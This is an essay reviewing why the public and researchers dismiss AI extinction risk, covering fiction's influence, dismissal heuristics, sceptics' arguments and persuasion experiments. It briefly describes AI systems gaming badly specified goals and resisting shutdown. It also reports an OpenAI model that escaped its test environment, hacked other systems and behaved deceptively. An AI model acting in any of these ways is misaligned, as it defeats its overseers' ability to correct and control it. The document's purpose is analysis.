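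Skynet, the villain of the Terminator films, is the usual example. Reason's *The Terminator* (2024) describes it as a military AI that becomes sentient, perceives humanity as a threat, and attacks with nuclear weapons and then with an army of metal skeletons. The argument that AI safety advocates make starts from the difficulty of telling a machine exactly what people want, and it doesn't require the machine to be sentient or to hate anyone.

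Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to shorten its waiting list. The system could help doctors treat patients faster, or it could make it harder for patients to join the list. Both would shorten the list, but the hospital wanted only the first. A weak system may never find the second method, but a more capable one will find more methods of every kind, including ones nobody thought to forbid. The system also can't shorten the list if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whether or not it feels anything. Advocates fear that a system far more capable than people would stop them from switching it off and would pursue its goal at the expense of everything its designers forgot to mention.

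The objection that a machine would have no reason to hate people therefore applies to the film but not to the argument. Better objections address the argument's steps. Designers may learn to describe goals well enough, or to build systems that accept correction. A system might never pursue one goal single-mindedly, or become capable enough to resist its operators.

In the *Terminator* films, Skynet attacks because it considers people a threat to it, which is close to AI safety advocates' claim that a system would resist being switched off. Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) comes closer still to their argument. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water for him and nearly drowns because he cannot make it stop, even though the broom bears him no ill will.

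Some members of the public seem to have worked out the difference for themselves. One participant in Nader and colleagues' focus groups thought an AI disaster was possible but would be nothing like the films. The participant expected an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another", which would destroy the world by accident while trying to optimise some product. In the study's survey, 228 people said AI could take over the world and only 87 said it could feel emotion. So at least 141 of the 228, or about 60%, thought a machine without feelings could take over.

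Advocates have sometimes encouraged the confusion. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists published a warning about AI in The Independent as a comment on *Transcendence*, a new film about a scientist who uploads his mind. A new film gives a newspaper a reason to print such an article, but it can also lead readers to treat the warning as publicity for the film.

### Whether the worry came from Hollywood

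AI researchers were describing the danger by the 1950s, although people who dismiss the warnings sometimes claim that Hollywood invented it. In a 1951 lecture Alan Turing, who had laid the foundations of computer science, predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1959 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, wrote that the explosion of machine intelligence he expected might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

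Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, gave the clearest early statement of the argument about goals. In 1960 he warned in the journal *Science* that people might be unable to interfere with a fast machine once they had started it, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was "the purpose which we really desire". HAL 9000 reached cinemas eight years later, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet followed in 1984. I. J. Good, a scientist who had also given the warning, advised the makers of *2001* and so helped to create its villain.

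Novelists and playwrights wrote about the dangers of intelligent machines before scientists did. Turing mentioned Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel whose characters destroy their machines for fear of being overtaken by them. Wiener illustrated his warning about machines with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice. In 1965 Good remarked that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed how to control a machine smarter than people, and added that it was sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. All three knew the stories, but they also gave reasons that readers can check without having read any fiction.

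Fiction influenced later advocates more. Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the idea that machines would soon surpass people, was a computer scientist and science fiction novelist. Eliezer Yudkowsky has traced his own interest to a passage in a collection of Vinge's stories that he read as a teenager. Science fiction may have influenced AI researchers in general too. The Royal Society heard evidence from interviews that its influence on them was significant, and called for a large survey of how it affected their choice of career and research.

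Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, considers this influence harmful because fiction makes certain ideas attractive to engineers whether or not they are sound, and crowds out alternatives. One such idea is superintelligence, which Grba argues could be replaced with the word "magic" in many accounts without changing their meaning. Companies benefit, in Grba's view, because talk of godlike machines makes their products seem important and draws attention away from the harm that existing systems do. Grba makes the same criticism of people who warn about AI and of company leaders who promise that it will cure disease and fix the climate.

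This account of how ideas spread is plausible, but Grba gives examples and doesn't measure how much fiction has changed what researchers do. The critique of the argument itself is weaker. Grba objects that software built for a fixed purpose would have no reason to make domination its ultimate aim. Advocates mostly agree, because they argue that a system would seek control only as a means to whatever goal people gave it. Grba's objection to plans to give AI "human values" is harder to answer, because these plans assume that people share a single set of values, and they don't. Wiener's advice to put in the purpose that "we" really desire has the same gap, because he didn't explain whose purpose that would be.

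## Arguments for and against dismissing the claim on sight

Nobody can examine every alarming claim. In one month a government minister might hear about solar storms, falling birth rates, a new strain of bird flu and machines that could end humanity, and each would take weeks to study properly. She has to reject most of these claims quickly, going by who is speaking and how strange the claim sounds. That can be reasonable even if a rejected claim turns out to be true, but not if she treats her quick judgement as if it came from careful study and ignores later evidence.

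### Four kinds of silliness

In 2012, when Cambridge researchers announced plans to study threats to human survival, one headline read "'Terminator centre' to open at Cambridge University". Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, discussed the coverage in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*. The silliness heuristic, as he described it, is a mental shortcut in which people reject a message as silly because of its surface features, before considering whether it is true.

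Sandberg distinguished four kinds of silliness. A claim is epistemically silly if it seems obviously false, wildly improbable or unsupported by credible experts. It is practically silly if believing it would change nothing for the listener, and socially silly if taking it seriously would make the listener look foolish. It is politically silly if discussing it would upset the listener's community, or if hardly anyone supports it.

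Only epistemic silliness bears on whether a claim is true. A politician who avoids the subject of AI because colleagues would laugh may be acting prudently, but their laughter is not evidence about machines. Sandberg thought that education and status gave no protection, and that important people were often more sensitive than others to social and political silliness.

The sense that a claim is obviously false comes from past experience, and nobody has experience of machines smarter than people. Sandberg compared two imaginary research proposals. If astronomers disagreed about whether an asteroid would hit the Earth, most people would pay for a better estimate. If someone proposed to study the risk of summoning demons, most people would refuse to fund it. Experts do disagree about AI, but many people treat it like the demons without checking whether there is any disagreement. Sandberg advised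 putting more effort into checking a claim the likelier it seems, the more it would matter if true, and the more work an early check could save.

Showing that a risk is small enough to ignore entirely takes a lot of evidence. A reply beneath the essay suggests a threshold of one in seven billion per year, at which even the death of everyone alive would amount to less than one expected death a year. Showing that a risk is that small would take three or four independent arguments, each 99.9% certain. A feeling that the idea is ridiculous is much less reliable than those arguments combined.

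### When absurdity is evidence

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, accepted that people are often right to reject a claim because it sounds absurd, such as the claim that an object will fall upward. He thought this habit misled them when they knew of a law that should override it, as with a helium balloon, or when they ignored a careful study because its conclusion sounded wrong. He thought it also misled them about any period long enough for everyday life to change, including any forecast fifty years ahead.

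One of his examples is the inventor Lee de Forest, whom American prosecutors accused of fraud in 1913. They cited his "absurd" statement that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic. Engineers did it two years later. The jury acquitted de Forest but convicted some of his business associates, who had been selling shares in radio.

Yudkowsky also made the stronger claim that, over the last few centuries, people who cried "Absurd!" would have predicted the future better by saying "I don't know". A commenter objected that he was remembering absurd ideas that had come true and forgetting those that had not. Some arithmetic supports the commenter. Suppose one person gives every absurd-sounding prediction a 1% chance and another gives each 50%. On the logarithmic score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy that heavily penalizes confident errors, the first person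 does worse only if more than about 15% of the predictions come true. Yudkowsky offered no count, and it would be surprising if wild predictions succeeded that often. But if one in ten came true, a person who gave each a 10% chance would score better than both. Absurd-sounding claims therefore deserve a low probability, but rarely a negligible one.

A month later, Yudkowsky wrote about science fiction in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He reported that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They argued as if the events in the films had happened on another planet and the only question was whether history would repeat itself, even though they did not believe the films were true.

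A storyteller has to choose one sequence of events, and each added detail makes the story less likely to come true. Someone can consistently give the plot of *The Matrix* one chance in a billion and still give a 10% chance that AI will cause some kind of catastrophe, so refuting the film does almost nothing to refute the general claim.

A claim's resemblance to a film is a modest reason to start with a lower probability that it is true. Entertaining ideas spread whether or not they are sound, while dull ones usually need some merit to spread. Of the ideas that reach a listener, those that sound like films are therefore probably wrong more often. The resemblance matters much less once the listener knows the reasons for the claim.

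### What a filter gains and loses

A hypothetical example shows the benefit and the risk of quick dismissal. Suppose a person hears 1,000 alarming claims, of which 10 are right. She discards anything that sounds silly, which removes 95% of the wrong claims and 50% of the right ones. About 54 claims remain, of which 5 are right. She has far fewer claims to study, and the share that are right has risen from 1% to about 9%, but she has also discarded half of the true warnings.

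The discarded pile contains about 945 claims, and each has roughly a 0.5% chance of being right. Studying them all to find the five or so that are right would be a poor use of her time. Suppose new evidence appears for one of them, and this evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is right as if it is wrong. The chance that the claim is right rises to about 5%. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence raises it to about 35%.

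She was right to discard the claim, but she would also be right to reconsider it. If she refuses, her estimate will stay at 0.5% whatever happens, and she will go on feeling sensible because most of the claims she discarded were wrong. She also can't safely rely on others to reconsider it for her. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a man who rejects evolution because monkeys obviously can't turn into people. Alexander dislikes the suggestion of letting other people challenge such a man, because it depends on them being less lazy than the man is.

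New evidence may also bear on only part of a claim. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is more likely if human-level AI is near than if it is a century away, so someone who had dismissed the arrival of such AI should reconsider. But the proof is about equally likely whether or not such AI would be dangerous, so it gives little reason to change one's mind about the danger.

### Krueger's eight rules of thumb

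David Krueger, an AI researcher who takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously, wrote *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails* to explain why so many of his colleagues had never examined the arguments. He argued that the claim breaks several rules that usually serve people well, so its supporters look at first glance like believers in a flat Earth. The table paraphrases his eight rules and adds how each applies now.

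| Rule of thumb | How it applies in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ignore a worry that only non-experts have | It doesn't apply, because many AI researchers share the worry |
| People who predict disaster from new technology are usually wrong | It still counts against the claim |
| Distrust a danger that nobody can explain concretely | It applies in part: advocates can explain how a badly specified goal causes harm, but the route to extinction remains speculative |
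| Distrust ideas that come from Hollywood | It doesn't apply, because Turing, Wiener and Good gave the warning before the famous films |
| Distrust claims that nobody can test | It applies in part: researchers can test whether AI does research, but not whether it would kill everyone |
| Distrust extreme predictions | It still counts against the claim |
| Trust your own experience of AI systems | It has weakened, because the systems are far more capable |
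| Don't plan for events too distant to foresee | It has weakened, because the forecasts of LEAP's experts imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 |

Krueger wrote the rules from the perspective of someone who had barely encountered the arguments, and he thought several of the rules rested on misunderstandings. He believed researchers should listen to a well-made case from someone they respect, but he was unsure whether they were obliged to if they had seen only a few headlines about Elon Musk.

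The rule about non-experts now fails most clearly, because some of the people making the claim work for AI developers and, even if mistaken, are not outsiders. In September 2026, after an engineer resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees of AI developers tended to be more concerned than junior ones. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport (2026) quotes both men and is appalled that they intend to continue their work.

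People who know the arguments well can still find most of the rules persuasive. The editor of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarises safety research, said that six of the eight rules on Krueger's list made him distinctly more sceptical, all except those about non-experts and Hollywood.

Another senior safety researcher complained that the list mocked sceptics by giving them weak versions of their own objections. The rule about testing, for instance, combines two different ideas. One is that people do poor work without quick feedback, a concern that had kept the researcher out of the field for years. The other is that people should trust only what someone has already verified. The second idea doesn't help with a warning about the future, because the listener has to decide what to do before anyone knows the outcome.

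### Judging the advocates from outside

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016) that people should look at the believers as well as the belief. He imagined visitors in robes who come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. The householder talks with them for an hour and cannot find a flaw in their case. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything he knows about such groups indicates that they are a cult. Cegłowski concluded that the householder should trust that knowledge and stay at home.

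Cegłowski was drawing on an essay that Scott Alexander later reposted as *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). As a young man, Alexander had read several crackpot histories and found each of them convincing. Since they contradicted one another, he decided that his being convinced of a claim was weak evidence for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled speaker can convince a listener of 95% of true claims and 90% of false ones. If the listener initially gave a claim a 1% chance of being true, being convinced should raise that estimate only to about 1.1%.

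Cegłowski thought that the people worried about AI resembled a religious movement in many ways. He said they expected a godlike being, offered several routes to immortality, felt great urgency and needed money. They also admired each other's most outlandish ideas and multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous stakes until nothing else seemed worth doing. He called the subject "string theory for computer programmers", meaning that it was absorbing and could not be tested by experiment.

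MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepted that looking like a crank is evidence against a person, but only until the listener has heard their reasons. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who doubted the Wright brothers for that reason was wrong. MIRI also imagined the crop scientist Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. An outsider would have dismissed him, because hardly anyone in history could truthfully have said that. MIRI thought that a good counterargument should work better against false claims than against true ones, and that objections to how a group looks work equally well against both.

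MIRI's reply goes too far. Groups that wrongly predict the end of the world probably resemble cults more often than groups that rightly warn of a danger, so the resemblance is some evidence against a group's claim. The reply also assumes that the listener can tell good reasons from bad ones, and Alexander's point was that he often couldn't. A listener in his position should look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's eloquence, such as whether events the advocates expected have happened.

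Cegłowski argued against the claim itself in 2016, and one of his better points was that AI had improved by learning from more data, not by redesigning itself. He saw no way to improve such a system repeatedly except by training it again. AI systems now help to improve their successors by writing code and running experiments, and METR concluded that progress at Anthropic had sped up. This is far from the scenario Cegłowski imagined, in which a joke-telling robot becomes tens of thousands of times funnier in a weekend and humanity dies laughing, but it makes the general idea of self-improvement harder to dismiss.

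Cegłowski's criticism of the believers has lasted better. He warned that people who expect a machine to take over the world may use this to justify seeking power themselves. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who then ran a startup investment firm and now runs OpenAI. MIRI replied that nobody should set the budget for nuclear safety according to the temperament of Leó Szilárd, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Both points are sound, so an outsider can distrust the people building AI and still think that what they are building could be dangerous.

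### The step that advocates skip

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, has made an objection that does not depend on what the advocates are like. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complained that Yudkowsky, in a long 2025 interview about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explained why superintelligence would be deadly but never how anyone would make it. If a speaker at a bioethics conference spent an hour on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, the audience would interrupt to ask why he thought anyone was about to clone one. Newport believes that after ChatGPT, people who had spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence arrived began to ask what would happen *when* it did. If pressed, he wrote, they answer that a slightly smarter AI will build a smarter one, which avoids explaining how to build the first.

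The strongest reply came from a commenter, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. The researcher argued that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and disagreed only about whether it would take five years or fifteen, people should certainly be discussing fences. People plan decades ahead for pensions and public works, and they move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. The researcher thought superintelligence within 20 years was about as likely as not, and that anyone 95% sure it would take longer was badly overconfident.

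Another reader pointed out that experts had also been too hopeful about self-driving cars and fusion power. The reader added that the human brain shows intelligence is physically possible, but mind reading is physically possible too, and nobody expects it soon. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the existence of brains to predict when machine intelligence will arrive, but it doesn't show that machine intelligence is far away.

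Each side tends to demand that the other prove its case. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, describes a debate with two colleagues who thought superintelligence was out of reach this century. They treated their view like the statement that all swans are white, which stands until someone produces a swan of another colour. Häggström replied that someone who preferred the opposite view could assume superintelligence is within reach until a critic proves that some obstacle makes it impossible. He thinks neither side is entitled to win by default.

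One of the colleagues then compared the worry to the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole. Häggström answered that physicists had published strong arguments that the accelerator was safe, and that nobody had done the same for AI. Cegłowski's talk opens with a similar case from before the first atomic test, when physicists asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated the energy that fusing nitrogen would release, rather than dismissing the idea, and found a satisfactory margin of safety. They could do this because they understood the physics, and no comparable theory exists for AI.

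Events since 2025 have weakened part of Newport's objection. He wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations, but models now complete twelve-hour tasks. He also wrote that nobody knew how to make an AI that could build advanced systems on its own, and researchers have begun to test how close current systems are to doing so.

In the Taiwanese news article *紐波特質疑超級智慧路徑，焦點在AI能否自行研究*, 林 (2026) reports mixed results from a test called CRUX. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the agents' work. Given six days in the first round, the agents handled the engineering but made little progress on the questions. In October 2026 the researchers tried again with newer models, seven days and a budget of $10,000 per agent. The agents designed better experiments, but the judges still rejected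 both of the agents' papers. The agents struggled to respond to criticism, abandon unpromising lines of work and explain what they had contributed. The test covered only two papers, and the judges knew that an AI had written the versions they reviewed.

According to 林, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe systems that write code and run experiments while people mostly decide which questions to pursue. Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if people kept that job. The speedup depends on how long the human part takes. If people's decisions take up a fifth of the time in a research project and AI does everything else instantly, research goes five times faster, and it cannot go any faster until machines take over the decisions too.

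Newport remains unconvinced. In September 2026 he wrote, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, that superintelligence was many key innovations away, and he called self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch". By November, 林 reports, he was arguing that a shortage of training data, major scientific breakthroughs or computing power could each hold progress back. Other sceptics have also begun to argue about what could limit progress. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI systems are starting to build themselves but denies that automating research is enough to produce superintelligence. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, warns against extending the trend line from school arithmetic to the Navier–Stokes problem, because learning more gets harder as people know more.

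These skeptics don't dismiss the claim on sight. They accept what AI can already do but dispute what follows from it, so later evidence could show who is right. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction in which advocates think AI is heading from the speed and scale they expect. An outsider who can't believe that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years can reject that timeline and still accept that AI is doing more and more of the work of building AI.

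### Sceptics and deniers

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, sorts doubters' objections into six groups. Some concern priorities, such as the view that superintelligence is too far off to matter now. Others are technical (people can always switch the machine off), ethical (smarter beings deserve to replace humanity) or about safety research itself (nobody can do it before the machines exist). A group he calls "biased" includes the argument that most AI researchers are not worried, and the rest are miscellaneous.

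He also sorts the doubters into groups: people who are not experts, experts in AI but not in its safety, professional sceptics, people who have not read the literature, people who have met only weak versions of the arguments, and people with a conflict of interest because their careers or shares depend on AI developing freely.

The classification is useful as a checklist, but Yampolskiy compares the doubters to climate change deniers. He defines denial as doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk" and urges readers to call it out. He uses the milder word "skepticism" for doubts about future superintelligence, since the evidence there is weaker and nobody can yet test such a system.

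The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Climate scientists reached a field-wide consensus about warming that they could measure. The consensus Yampolskiy refers to is largely that of the AI safety community, whose members mostly joined because they were worried. By setting aside other AI researchers as the wrong experts, he leaves almost nobody qualified to disagree. Grace's survey found no such consensus among AI researchers as a whole. Yampolskiy writes that facts "are not subject to a vote", which is a good reply to sceptics who appeal to numbers but also undermines a definition of denial that depends on consensus.

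Explaining disagreement by motive doesn't settle the question either. An AI researcher may reject the warning because it would make him "the bad guy", as one commenter on Krueger's list put it. An advocate may believe it because it makes her important and brings in donations. Yampolskiy admits that he would benefit if his field grew. Outsiders can reasonably consider these interests on both sides, but they still have to look at the arguments.

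He also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature and remain unconvinced. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite Bostrom's work but reject its picture of AI as something like a separate species. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a technology like electricity and may have very large effects.

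Yampolskiy dismisses some arguments on sight himself. He calls Cegłowski's arguments from emus, Einstein's cat and others too weak to be worth describing, and says that their names hint at their quality. Some of the arguments are serious despite their joking names. The argument named after *Gilligan's Island*, a comedy about castaways, is that intelligence is spread across a whole civilisation, so a brilliant mind on its own may achieve little. MIRI took it seriously enough to answer that many copies of an AI could work together and share whatever each of them learned. Yampolskiy also lists "alchemists" among the insults aimed at safety researchers, but in the talk Cegłowski compared everyone who tries to understand the mind, including himself, to the alchemists, and praised them as careful experimenters.

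The *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* avoids the comparison with denial by sorting positions according to where they depart from the argument that AI threatens extinction. Its categories include "fizzlers", who expect progress to slow to a halt, and "solvabilists", who expect people to solve the safety problem in time. This makes it easier to see what evidence would change each group's minds. If the judges accept the next papers in the CRUX test, for example, fizzlers should take the result seriously, but solvabilists could reasonably remain unworried.

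## Experiments on what changes people's minds

Most experiments have found that reading or hearing a warning about AI makes people slightly more worried about it, even though they tested very different people, from blog readers to a lecture audience. Researchers know much less about how long the worry lasts, whether anyone acts on it, and how much it matters who gives the warning.

### What one essay or news story does

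Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* describes an experiment that Scott Alexander ran on his blog's readers some years before ChatGPT. Each reader was assigned one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date, and then said how concerned they were about AI. Four of the essays argued that advanced AI was dangerous, and the fifth, a placebo, discussed whether people live in a computer simulation. Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays were about equally effective, and together significantly more effective than the placebo. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

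A month is a long follow-up in this field, where most researchers question people only once. But over a third of the 3,627 people who took the first survey skipped the second, and 60% of readers already knew the debate fairly well. One reader suspected that some of the change was due to politeness, and wondered whether an experimenter "less beloved" than Alexander would get the same result.

On the same kind of scale, readers' average rating of the chance that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, while their rating of the chance of human-level AI before 2100 rose only from 5.7 to 5.9. These are before-and-after averages, not comparisons with the placebo. Still, a newspaper article probably won't change a hostile audience's opinion about whether human-level AI will arrive, since long essays barely changed a friendly audience's.

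News items seem to persuade people with no special interest in the subject too. Georgiadis, in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, showed 500 Americans and Dutch people an article or a video and questioned them just before and just after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. But the study had no control group, and people who are asked the same question again right after watching a clip about extinction can easily guess which answer the researcher wants. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, 79% of participants reported more concern after spending about three minutes with an explanation of catastrophic risks. This is even weaker evidence, because people are poor judges of how much they have just changed their minds.

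### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics object to warnings of extinction because they think the warnings frighten people and draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the warnings distract people in this way, using 10,800 participants across three experiments. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited through Prolific, whose users see less risk from AI than the general public does.

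In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about extinction, one about present harms and one about benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read only about extinction also rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms. This effect was smaller in the third experiment, and it was no longer significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

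One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. Hoes and Gilardi then ran the third experiment with 4,800 new people and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Their figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so this result is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2. The larger fall in the second experiment was probably due to chance, though a small distraction effect could still exist.

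Hoes was not trying to help the people who warn about extinction. In her announcement of the paper, she said that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes the announcement and objects to that phrase, but accepts the finding and adds that people who worry about one danger from AI usually worry about others too.

The experiments survey individual readers, so they cannot settle the critics' additional concern about institutions. A research funder has a fixed budget, so money for studying extinction may well come out of the money for studying bias, even if all its board members care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction between individuals and institutions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make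 documented harms less visible.

### A lecture audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's opinions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the survey both times.

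Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs. Those who knew least beforehand changed their answers most.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
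|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to follow the objections, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to support an explanation. A simpler explanation for the pattern among everyone else is that people who had already heard the arguments learned little that was new. Alexander found no clear link between familiarity and persuasion. His readers with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, compared with 0.5 overall, but he did not think the difference meant much in a smaller group.

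The survey's measure of familiarity is also a problem, because it asked people only after the event how much they had known beforehand. Someone whose mind Soares had just changed may have felt that she had known very little, and someone who had heard nothing surprising may have felt like an expert. Either effect would produce some of the gradient in the table even if prior knowledge made no difference.

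The larger difficulty is that the audience was already concerned about the risk. Before Soares spoke, the typical member put it at around 50%. AI researchers answering an almost identical question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, gave a median of 5%. Before the talk, 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. People who think the subject is science fiction are unlikely to attend a lecture about it, so the event provides little evidence about how to persuade them. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the six-point rise came from the arguments and how much from the social pressure of a room where most people agreed with the speaker.

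Six points out of a hundred is 6% of the scale, close to the 5% found by Alexander (half a point out of ten) and by Hoes and Gilardi (a quarter of a point out of five). The scales measure different things, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But an advocate who hopes to convert an audience with one good talk should probably expect an effect of about this size.

### Whether the date or the speaker matters

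UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that earlier forecasts of job losses from AI generally did not make people more worried about technological unemployment than later ones, although advocates often suppose that people would care more if they knew how soon the danger might arrive. In March 2024, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, or to read no forecast. Taken together, the three forecasts did make people more worried, but none of them changed support for a universal basic income, for limits on automation or for retraining.

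Only the 2060 forecast, taken by itself, significantly raised worry about losing a job. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the researchers suggested people found the distant date more credible. If so, advocates with short timelines may lose listeners by stating the date they believe in. But Menon and Zhang did not measure how credible people found the forecasts. The explanation also fits badly with the polls in which Americans expected AGI within a few years, unless those answers were guesses. And the experiment was about jobs, so people might respond differently to dates for a catastrophe.

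There is even less evidence about who should give the warning. A proper test would attribute the same words to a scientist, a company head or a campaigner, chosen at random. Researchers have done this for related subjects, such as AI's effect on the environment, but apparently not for warnings of extinction. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* showed American voters unattributed statements by Sam Altman, the investor Marc Andreessen, the White House adviser David Sacks, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV. Voters agreed most with the Pope and next most with Hawley, but they didn't know who was speaking, so the result shows only how they responded to the statements.

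Comparing different videos doesn't show why some are more persuasive than others. One of the most effective items in Georgiadis's study seems to have been a CNN report featuring Stephen Hawking. One reader of the study credited Hawking's reputation as a genius, while another credited James Barrat, who also appears in the clip and whom that reader considered an excellent speaker. The study provides no way to separate these explanations because both men were in the same clip.

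The most suggestive evidence comes from focus groups. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

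Between the two rounds, details emerged about an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment, hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the three executives with this story. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious judged the effect sizable and wrote that people no longer saw the future dangers as "implausible cases of fearmongering".

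This is a plausible account of why some listeners reject a warning, since they can dismiss an executive as a salesman more easily than they can dismiss something that has happened. But the evidence is weak, because Engagious compared different people at different times, gave no figures for the effect, and changed other parts of the script. The second script also admitted that AI risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming *2001*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, yet they took the warning more seriously than the first groups had. The admission may have disarmed them, or the real incident may have mattered so much that the films made no difference.

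Distrust of executives also undermines their reassurances. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) found that 26% of Americans trust statements by government and technology leaders that AI will not cause widespread job losses, while 67% do not. So a listener who rejects Amodei's warning because he runs an AI company may not believe a rival executive who says everything is fine.

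### The case against appealing to extinction

Some people who take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously think advocates should mostly stop talking about it in public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement, and that campaigners should start with harms people can picture, such as job loss or a child's attachment to a chatbot. It gives three psychological reasons why extinction is a poor subject for a campaign.

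The first reason is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death defend their existing view of the world and push the message away. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose the longest task an AI can complete takes a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After a year it is four hours. Someone who expects another three hours each year will predict ten hours after three years, but the true figure will be 64 hours. Forecasts of very fast progress therefore feel unrealistic even to people who accept the trend. The third is that people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films depict one, but Trippenbach and colleagues think these depictions make audiences think the subject belongs with superhero villains.

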